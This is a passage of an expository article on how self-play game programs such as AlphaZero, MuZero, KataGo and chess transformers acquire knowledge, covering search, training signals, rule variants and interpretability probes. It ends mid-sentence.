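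A second experiment with rule 54 comes closer to the contrast between minimax and AlphaZero. Some networks had to predict the row after 64 steps directly. Others first wrote out every fourth row along the way, so they could simulate the automaton. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they picked up more patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably found the short rule and were applying it by brute force, so they no longer needed the patterns.

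For chess, Finzi and colleagues argue by analogy. Minimax corresponds to simulating every step, which takes more computation than any computer can perform. AlphaZero's network corresponds to the patterns a predictor needs when it can't run that simulation, and computation during training produced those patterns. The argument is in an appendix, and they didn't measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's network or its games. Their chess measurements used games people had played online. Self-play would be harder to measure because the games change as the player improves, and their estimates normally assume data from one fixed source.

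Epiplexity is defined by the best program that runs within the time limit, whether or not anyone can find it. For Nim that program is tiny, yet Zhou and Riis's network failed to learn it. If chess had an equally short and fast formula that nobody has discovered, its true epiplexity would be small too, and AlphaZero's parameters would be an inefficient substitute. Such a formula is unlikely, because the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with board size, but that doesn't rule one out on the 8 by 8 board.

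### Tablebases and solved checkers

Endgame tablebases raise the same puzzle, though they involve no learning. They list the result of perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. Programs build them by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished positions and works backwards, much as in the Nim example. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* counts 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions with seven pieces, and the tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. That is still tens of billions of times the size of the rules.

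The tables go well beyond what human experts know. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, notes that some seven-piece positions take over 500 moves to win, and that neither people nor programs would find many of those moves without the tables. The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. Marc Bourzutschky found a win that takes 584 moves with eight pieces and no pawns.

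The solution of checkers extended this from endgames to a whole game. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the work took from 1989 to 2007, with an interruption of several years. Their method had two parts that met in the middle:

- Backward search worked out the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. These 39 trillion positions fit into 237 gigabytes.
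- Forward search started from the opening and looked for a strategy that never loses, following each line until it reached a position with a known result. This took roughly 10¹⁴ computations.

Forward search could skip most of the game's positions because proving that one side can at least draw takes only one good move for that side at each turn. The program still has to consider every reply the opponent could make.

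Grandmasters had suspected for decades that checkers was a draw, so the proof's conclusion was no surprise, but some of its details were new. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the proof's main lines with published human analysis, they found only minor mistakes, all in the human analysis. Their checkers program Chinook had already corrected a bigger error. Masters had believed for 97 years that White wins a certain position, and Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinook refuted this in less than a second.

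Schaeffer and colleagues started the proof's forward search with a line of play from human books, which they say was not essential, and used Chinook's estimates to decide which positions to examine first. These choices affected how long the proof took, but whether a position was won, lost or drawn followed from the rules alone.

None of this used a neural network or practice games. Knowledge beyond that of human experts can therefore come from rules and computation, without learning. As Schaeffer and colleagues put it, "Deep search implicitly uncovers knowledge".

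Learning matters when a game is too big to solve this way. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, about the square of the number in checkers, and expected it to stay unsolved for a long time. A table covers only the positions it lists, so the seven-piece tables can't evaluate a position with twenty pieces. AlphaZero's network can evaluate any legal position, although it is sometimes wrong.

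### Parameters, random seeds and the word "information"

One objection is that tens of millions of parameters needn't contain much information, since many may be redundant. Finzi and colleagues agree that the space needed to store all the weights can greatly overstate what a network has learned, so they estimate epiplexity from the course of training. Those estimates are still rough, because their simple method typically gives a figure several times higher than their more rigorous one.

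Nobody has published such an estimate for AlphaZero, but the puzzle would remain even if most of the network were redundant. If 99% of a network with 20 million four-byte parameters were redundant, the remaining 800 kilobytes would still be over a thousand times the size of the rules.

Another objection is that training also takes random numbers as input. AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, and self-play adds random noise to the search and draws some moves at random. These numbers add Shannon information to the finished network, and two runs will end with different weights. But they are generated without any reference to chess, so they can't be the source of the network's chess knowledge. A pseudorandom generator could also supply all of them from a short seed, which would make the whole run deterministic, at least on hardware that repeats its calculations exactly. AlphaZero reached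 similar strength in every independent training run, so its skill didn't depend on particular random numbers, and retrograde analysis doesn't use any.

Someone who follows Adriaans can accept every fact above and still object that AlphaZero discovered consequences that were in the rules all along. Finzi and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics behind this objection. They write that whatever AlphaZero gained in chess, "it is not Shannon or algorithmic information". To that extent, the remaining disagreement is only about what to call the result of a long computation.

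However, the new definitions distinguish cases that the old ones can't. Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same for rules 15, 30 and 54, yet networks learned the first at once, the second never and the third gradually. Anyone deciding which data to train a network on needs a measure that separates these cases. The data processing inequality counts everything that follows from the rules as already known, so it doesn't show that self-generated data are useless for training. In principle, anyone with the rules of chess could work out AlphaZero's weights, but DeepMind needed 5,000 chips and nine hours to do it.

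## What does the win signal add, and must the rules be given?

AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to work out the position after each move and to decide who had won at the end. The rules and the moves of a game determine the winner, so by Shannon's measure the win signal adds no information to them. But the rule for deciding the winner is the only part of the rules that makes one position better than another.

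If the earlier game of taking one or two stones from a pile is changed so that whoever takes the last stone loses instead of winning, the legal moves stay the same, but the piles that lose for the player to move change from 3, 6 and 9 to 1, 4 and 7. A player facing five stones should now take one instead of two. Someone who knew only the legal moves would have no reason to prefer either move.

### Results and search targets in bits

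A game without draws has two possible results, so each result carries at most one bit, and less if one side is the favourite. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run of 4.9 million games therefore produced at most 4.9 million bits of results, or about 0.6 megabytes, and its 40-day run of 29 million games produced at most 3.6 megabytes. For comparison, a network with 20 million four-byte parameters takes up 80 megabytes.

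The search gave the network far more numbers to learn from than the game result did. At each position, the network also had to match the search's distribution over up to 362 moves (361 points and a pass). Silver and colleagues used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions in the three-day run, or about 1.4 billion positions, counting repeats. Identifying one move out of 362 takes 8.5 bits, so even if each target had been only the move the search visited most, a game of 200 moves could supply up to 1,700 bits from the search and one bit from the result. Full visit counts can hold much more, since recording an arbitrary split of 1,600 simulations among 362 moves takes over 1,300 bits for each position.

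These are upper limits, and the network already predicts much of a typical target. In the earlier example with ten simulations, learning the target exactly would have reduced the policy loss by 0.57 nats, or about 0.8 bits. At that rate, 200 positions would supply around 160 bits, still far more than the game's result does.

So the results carried little information, and most of what the network had to fit came from the search. The results still mattered, because the search evaluated positions using the network's values, which the network had learned from the results of earlier games. If DeepMind had reversed the sign of every result, in finished games and inside the search, the number of bits would have stayed the same, but AlphaGo Zero would have learned to lose.

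The count also can't show that a program needs search targets. Boige and colleagues trained networks by value iteration, without search targets. In Connect Four and on a 7×7 Hex board, this produced more accurate values than an AlphaZero program trained on the same number of positions. In Othello and 9×9 Go, however, their networks picked moves by looking one move ahead and played worse than a program with a full search. Nobody has yet reported results for this method in chess or full-size Go.

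### Territory and score in KataGo

The result of a Go game leaves out most of what scoring determines. Scoring assigns the points on the board to the two players and compares their totals to find the winner, but a win by half a point and a win by sixty are both recorded as +1.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. KataGo's network is also trained to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. Ownership provides up to 361 extra training targets per game, but these carry far less information than 361 independent bits because neighbouring points often have the same owner.

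Wu objects that AlphaZero's method gives the value network "only one noisy binary result per entire game". If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. With ownership targets, the error is large in that corner and small elsewhere, so the network should need fewer games to correct the misjudgement. KataGo uses its ownership predictions only to speed up training, not to choose moves, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

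KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, after training for 19 days on about 27 graphics processors. That is 1.4 processor-years, roughly 50 times less than the 74 or so that ELF OpenGo used. To find out why KataGo needed so much less computation, Wu repeated about two days of its training, leaving out one component at a time.

| Component left out | Increase in training time for the same strength |
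|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 1.65 times |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Varying the amount of search | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration, with its traces removed from the targets | 1.25 times |

The ownership and score targets made the biggest difference, but they explain only a small part of the saving. Even all six factors multiplied together give about 9, well short of the 50-fold saving. Wu thinks the short runs understate the effects of several techniques and that differences in implementation explain some of the remaining gap. Not all of the saving came from the rules, since the Go-specific inputs include human concepts such as ladders, a type of forced capture.

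Varying the amount of search helps because game results are scarce. Early in training, KataGo used 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions searched with 600. This averages 225 simulations a move, so KataGo could finish more than twice as many games with the same computation as it could using 600 on every move.

### MuZero's learned model

KataGo and AlphaZero both needed the rules to search. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searched without them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with three neural networks:

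- The representation network turns the current board and recent history into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value.

Training takes a position from a finished game and runs the model through the five moves that followed. It adjusts all three networks together so that, after each move, the predicted policy matches the search's distribution and the predicted value matches the game's result, without requiring the hidden state to represent the board.

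| Inside the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| After a move | The rules give the new position | The dynamics network gives a new hidden state |
| Available moves | The rules exclude illegal moves everywhere | The rules exclude them only in the current position |
| End of the game | The search stops and uses the exact result | The search can continue past the end and uses the predicted value |

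MuZero still received the legal moves in the current position, the board after each move, and the result from its environment, the program that ran the actual games. The designers also chose how to encode moves. In chess, they encoded the square a piece left, the square it reached and any promotion. They gave the chess network the last 100 positions, because it couldn't otherwise have predicted draws correctly. Illegal moves never occurred in the games, so the network quickly learned not to suggest them.

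When both programs ran 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. MuZero also kept up with AlphaZero in Go when both searched for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

A learned model works better in some games than in others. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) compared smaller versions of AlphaZero and MuZero and found that they were about equally strong in 9×9 Go, but that AlphaZero was clearly stronger in Othello. A single move in Othello can flip pieces all over the board, which may make the next position harder to predict.

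MuZero also learns only an approximation of the rules. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an additional network to reconstruct the board from MuZero's hidden states. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the reconstructions were accurate a few moves ahead but blurred after 20 moves. In Gomoku, the search sometimes placed stones on occupied points or continued after one side had won. This did little harm, because the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. In Go, the search averaged the predicted values, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. These programs were much smaller than DeepMind's, whose model may have been more accurate.

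A program can learn the rules it needs from experience, as long as something else enforces them. MuZero's environment applied the rules only once for each move played, whereas AlphaZero applied them throughout its search. This difference matters when trying a move is slow or expensive.

But a player learns only from the situations it reaches. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games, and it beat the human testers' scores in 51 of them. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of actions before scoring any points.

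### Nine altered versions of chess

If a program's knowledge comes from the rules, changing the rules should change the knowledge. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) tested this with former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. They trained AlphaZero from scratch, with the same training settings, on classical chess and on nine variants, each with one main rule change.

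They then estimated what each piece was worth. For each version, they took 10,000 self-play games and fitted a simple formula that predicted the result from the difference between the two players' numbers of each type of piece. The table gives the values for five of the versions, with a pawn counting as 1.

| Version | Rule change | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
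| No-castling | Castling is illegal | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins instead of drawing | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also move one square sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The classical values are close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn. In Torpedo and Pawn-sideways chess, pawns are more mobile, so every other piece is worth fewer of them. A classical player would normally not give up a knight for two pawns, but AlphaZero often did so in Pawn-sideways chess. Smaller differences in the table may not mean much. For example, the rook lost almost a pawn in value under Stalemate=win, a rule change that Kramnik thought had only a minor effect on the game.

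Changing the rules also changed which openings work. In classical chess, when White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares, AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin Defence, as many human experts do. White's main reply is to castle, so this line disappears in No-castling chess, where AlphaZero has no comparably strong preference. The Chigorin Defence is slightly inferior but playable for Black in classical chess. It seems to lose in Pawn-sideways chess, where White won every game in a small sample played at one minute a move.

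Stalemate=win separates the two uses of the rules, because it has the same legal moves as classical chess and changes only the scoring. To measure how far each variant's opening preferences had moved from the classical ones, Tomašev and colleagues calculated how many extra bits it takes to record the first 20 moves of a classical game, ten by each side, with a code based on the variant's preferences. Converted from their units, the result is about 4 bits for Stalemate=win and 35 for Pawn-sideways. Some of the 4 bits may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

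The new scoring mattered more in endgames. Stalemate ended 37% of the games that had a winner, but this figure overstates its importance because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could also have given checkmate. Changing who wins had a small effect in chess because few positions depend on stalemate. In the stone game, the same kind of change altered the result for most pile sizes.

This experiment is more direct evidence than AlphaZero's success at ordinary chess that the knowledge depends on the rules. The learning method, network design and settings were the same for every version, so they can't explain why a queen is worth 9.5 pawns in one and 5.9 in another. Human games can't explain it either, because AlphaZero used none and hardly any existed for these variants. The experiment doesn't show how close the programs came to perfect play. Tomašev and colleagues had no established opponents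 to test them against, so they relied partly on Kramnik's judgement of the games.

A change of rules doesn't always require a new network. KataGo's network receives some of the rules as inputs, including how the game handles repeated positions and how many points the second player gets for moving second. These settings and the board size varied randomly across its training games, and a single network learned to play under all of them.

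## How much of the skill comes from search?

MuZero still searched, though it did not use the game's rules within its search. AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much weaker a program can be without search. After the 40-day training run, Silver and colleagues tested it in a tournament both with and without search. It rated 5,185 when it searched for five seconds a move, and 3,055 when it just played the move its network's policy ranked highest.

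By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points gives the bare network an expected score of about one point in 211,000 games. Nobody has played that many games, and the estimate relies on opponents of intermediate strength to connect the two ratings, but the network would clearly almost never win. It was still a strong player, with an expected score of 37% against AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten the European champion. AlphaGo Fan rated 3,144 in the same tournament, using search and 176 graphics processors.

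The gap of 2,130 points understates what search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The bare network played its tournament matches without search, but search had already chosen the moves in its self-play games and produced its training targets. Part of the network's 3,055 points therefore comes from search too.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to guide a search rather than to play alone. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) makes this point about chess networks of the same kind. The visit counts of a search are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search, and such a player reaches different positions from those in the training games. A network trained to play alone might have rated above 3,055.

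### Search for training and search for playing

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the three uses of search in MuZero. They trained several versions on eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three video games, and three tasks controlling a simulated body. The table gives the median score across the tasks, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0% and the full program scores 100%.

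| What the program used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looked one move ahead to make training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and choosing moves in the final test | 100% |

Search during training therefore accounts for about 44 of the 53 points between the top and bottom rows. Using search to make training targets helped about as much as using it to choose moves during training, and doing both gave roughly the sum of the two gains.

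These medians are weak evidence about board games, since Go was the only two-player game among the eight tasks. Using search in the final test made a small difference in most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program swings up a two-jointed pendulum. In Go, using search to produce training targets also helped more than using it to choose moves during training.

Even shallow search was useful for training. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to two moves ahead, with the same number of simulations, the policy still learned reasonably well, even in Go. More simulations generally helped, but too many made the results worse in many tasks.

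A different kind of search could even do harm. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS in trained programs with breadth-first search, which examines all moves without regard to the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator instead of the learned model. They suggest that the value estimates were unreliable for moves the policy rarely chose. MCTS mostly avoids such moves, so the policy helps it avoid unreliable estimates as well as search faster.

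Hamrick and colleagues compared the versions after the same number of learning steps, not the same amount of computation. A program that skips the search could use the time saved for more training, and their results don't show how much of the gap this would close.

### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can substitute for search during play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. An existing program plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each snapshot was from perfect play.

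On each board, strength stayed flat at first, then rose steadily with training computation and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. Jones notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won, but says this may be a coincidence.

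Jones then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play. At that rate, a program that searches 64 positions per move could maintain its strength without search if it had about 34 times as much training.

Jones had expected a given gain in skill to take much less computation during play than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across all positions. But training only has to be done once, while search has to be repeated at every move.

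All of Jones's networks learned from searches of 64 positions, so the extra training included more searching. The exchange rate applies to search during play and doesn't show what would happen if training used no search. It may also differ in other games such as Go, although *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from computation in Connect Four and Pentago. If Go followed the Hex slope of 500 points for each tenfold increase, AlphaGo Zero's bare network would need about 18,000 times as much training to gain the 2,130 points it got from five seconds of search.

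### Chess from a single look at the board

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and its open-source recreation, Leela Chess Zero, with and without search. Different versions played the policy's top move, used the value network to compare the positions one move ahead, or ran MCTS with 400 simulations.

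| Program | Policy only | Value, one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Searching with 400 simulations added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. These gaps imply that AlphaZero with search would score 98% against its policy alone, and Leela 96%. The gap was much larger for AlphaGo Zero in Go, but it searched for five seconds per move, which allowed far more than 400 simulations. Leela's value network, looking one move ahead, was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Leela's better network made up for nearly all of AlphaZero's search, as Jones's results would suggest.

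Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind also trained their own chess player without self-play. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion evaluations. To choose a move, the transformer predicts the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest value.

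The transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 against humans in blitz, a fast form of chess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the result against humans grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues avoid that label, because online ratings are well above those from over-the-board play and nobody has tested these networks in games with long thinking times. The transformer also had help from the chess engine Stockfish when its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win. If Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the transformer played the engine's choice. Without this help, it sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game.

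The transformer can play without search because it was trained on evaluations that Stockfish generated by searching. Those searches took the equivalent of 8,864 days (about 24 years) on one processor. Even so, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move rated 412 points higher than the transformer. Ruoss and colleagues write that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than the engine that supplied the data. AlphaZero avoids that limit because its search improves along with its network.

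The strongest search-free chess networks also learned from search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. Using its policy alone, without search, the new transformer rated 2,374 in a tournament where DeepMind's transformer was set at 2,299, and it needed about a fifty-sixth as much computation per move as DeepMind's. Monroe and colleagues reused existing games because generating them is by far the most expensive part of AlphaZero's method. *Search-contempt* (2025) puts that cost at millions of dollars.

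Miłosz and colleagues trained a released Chessformer network further through self-play, this time without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of a set of chess puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. It learned no solution to which the original network had given less than about 5% probability. This kind of training reinforces only the moves that the network plays, so the network has trouble learning good moves that it almost never tries. The run was short, however, and longer training might achieve more.

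"Search-free" means that no search program surrounds the network. According to Miłosz and colleagues, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found signs that Leela's policy network looks ahead at future moves internally. Its 15 layers limit how much of this it can do for one move, whereas a search can continue as long as time allows. Miłosz and colleagues also describe puzzles in which the middle layers of such a network find the winning move, but the last layer ranks a safer one higher. Search usually corrects this. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela played the right first move in 99.1% of these "forgotten" puzzles when it searched 2,048 positions.

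### The network's design

Some of the strength that people credit to self-play or search came from better networks. Silver and colleagues compared networks using the same training games and the same search, and found that two changes in AlphaGo Zero added about 600 Elo points each. One was residual layers, which add their output to their input and so make deep networks easier to train. The other was a single network for both policy and value, which predicted moves slightly less accurately but game results more accurately. Sharing the network also saved computation, but Silver and colleagues think it helped mainly because learning both tasks together made the network's internal representation more general.

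For comparison, the final version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. The two design changes could explain most of that lead if their effects carry over from the experiment. They could also have had a larger effect during self-play, where a better network produces better games for the next round of training. The experiment excludes this because it used a fixed set of games.

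Network design still matters in chess. The 191-million-parameter Chessformer used by Monroe and colleagues was rated 278 points above an older Leela network of about the same size when both played from the policy alone. With search, its advantage was just over 100 points. Differences in training may explain part of these gaps, but in a controlled test on much smaller networks, a new way of representing how squares relate to each other added 83 points by itself.

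### Self-play with little or no search

The chess transformers learned from the results of search, but other programs have learned from self-play without a tree search in training. The oldest well-known example is TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s for backgammon, a two-player race game played with dice. It learned from its own games to predict the winner, and chose moves by comparing the positions one or two moves ahead.

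TD-Gammon became strong at backgammon through self-play without deep search. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that it reached a strong intermediate level when given only the position of the pieces. A version that was also given hand-crafted features, which drew on human knowledge, came extremely close to the best human players.

DeepMind's DeepNash used no search in training or in play, though its designers added some processing after training to remove unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. It played Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the online platform Gravon and reached third place. It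 also won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs. DeepNash played at expert level but did not surpass the best people.

Ataraxos did so three years later. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Its training cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier industrial work on the game had used millions of dollars' worth of computation.

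Ataraxos trained through self-play without search and used search only in the games it played afterward. Before each move in those games, it guessed several possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, played out candidate moves under each one, and used the results to adjust its policy for that move, the same kind of adjustment it made in training. The comparison with DeepNash doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Ataraxos also had a different learning method and a very fast simulator.

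*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that surpassed people without searching at any stage. Generals.io is an online war game in which two players expand their armies across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. The program learned by policy gradient, a method that makes moves more likely if they lead to better results than expected and less likely if worse. The reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and games lasted about 730 turns on average.

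After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. During play it ran on a laptop and evaluated its network once per turn.

Two details make this result less surprising. A turn lasts half a second, so human opponents have little time to think ahead, which probably makes them easier to beat than in a slow board game. Straka and colleagues also had to make the task easier at first. A program that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so they began training with the generals two to six steps apart and gradually increased the distance.

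### Computation with and without a tree

The Generals.io program shows that superhuman play doesn't always require tree search, but no comparable result shows that a program can reach that level without large amounts of computation. In Hex, Jones found that training with less than a certain amount of computation produced play no better than random, and that this minimum roughly quadrupled each time the board grew by one row and column. Ataraxos needed far less computation than earlier Stratego programs, but its simulator still ran millions of steps a second.

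Tree search is a good use of computation when a program can try out moves quickly and accurately. It gives the network a separate training target for each position, whereas with policy gradient the program has to determine which of several hundred moves affected the result. Search also lets a program put more computation into the current position, and the best chess programs still use it this way. With a Chessformer network and search, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-program knockout tournament.

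It is still uncertain how much more efficient tree search is. Measuring this would require training two Go or chess programs with the same network and total computation, one with search and one without. Hamrick and colleagues matched the number of learning steps rather than total computation, and Jones used search in every training run.

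## How far beyond human knowledge did these systems go?

A program can search far more positions than a person can, so it could beat every human player even if it judged each position as people do. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of using ideas that people already have, and ideas that people lack. Match scores can't separate these, so most of the evidence comes from studying which moves the programs prefer and what their networks compute.

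### Corner sequences in Go

Over centuries, Go players have worked out joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues recorded when such sequences first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run. The program found several that professionals commonly play. After 10 hours it still favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has claimed. Professionals play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a previously unknown variation.

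Its games developed in a similar way. After three hours it went after captures greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it was building influence and territory, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. The chase succeeds unless another stone stands in the way. Human beginners learn this early because they can follow one forced sequence of moves and ignore everything else. AlphaGo Zero's search spreads its simulations over many moves, and its network had to connect a fight in one corner with a stone in the opposite corner. That may be why ladders took so long, but Silver and colleagues didn't test any explanation.

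The most famous new move came from an earlier program, AlphaGo Lee, which had first trained on human games. Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. The move shows that a program can depart from human play even after learning from it.

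The larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, was much stronger than the network trained for three days and slightly closer to professional play. It predicted professionals' moves in 51.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the three-day network, so AlphaGo Zero did not move steadily away from human play.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network had learned concepts that people use, such as king safety or a threat to the queen. They took up to 100,000 positions from human games and calculated each concept's value in each position, using formulas from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation and 116 definitions of their own. They ran the positions through the network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each layer produced. For every concept, layer and stage of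 training, they fitted a probe, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of these numbers. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero.

The pieces on the board determine nearly all of these concepts, so a powerful enough probe could compute them from the board alone. McGrath and colleagues therefore kept the probe simple. If it fails on the raw board but succeeds on a later layer, the network has made the concept easier to extract.

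The measure of each probe's accuracy was r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For probes predicting Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² was very low early in training. By 64,000 of the million training steps, it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onward. Many other concepts emerged in the same short period.

| Training steps, out of 1 million | What AlphaZero learned |
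|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The importance of having more material |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility, among others |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Common opening moves |
| Around 128,000 | Piece values close to the conventional ones |

Vladimir Kramnik reviewed games between successive versions before seeing these results and reached similar conclusions. He found that the version at 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complicated positions, and that between 32,000 and 64,000 steps the system improved mainly at evaluating king safety.

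AlphaZero's opening play, however, developed in the opposite direction from that of humans. Before 1800, White almost always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the first move had an entropy of only 0.33 bits. By the end of the 20th century, players had taken up other openings and the entropy had risen to 1.87 bits. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely, which gives 4.32 bits, and narrowed them to roughly 3.

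AlphaZero's opening preferences also depended partly on chance. Human experts long considered the Berlin Defence slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero's network gave the Berlin about 90% of the probability. In the other two, it gave nearly as much to the traditional reply, a pawn move. The two replies are about equally good, so a program's strong preference for one doesn't show that the other is worse. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero came to favour corner sequences in self-play that were new to professionals, but this doesn't prove that they improved on the old ones.

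A successful probe shows only that something in the network varies with the concept, so the network may be using a related pattern instead. Probes also can't reveal new ideas, because someone has to define a concept before a probe can test for it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People had already noticed some of AlphaZero's habits by studying its games, such as its tendency to advance pawns at the edges of the board (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of their later paper). But people tend to find patterns they already have words for, so Schut and colleagues searched the network for concepts without using human labels.

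They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably require something that the program learned late. In each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines from the same search. Let z⁺ be the numbers in one layer of the network at some point in the preferred line, and z⁻ the corresponding numbers in a worse line. They looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

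v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, while keeping the sum of the weights' absolute values as small as possible. The weights then describe something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of these candidates described familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

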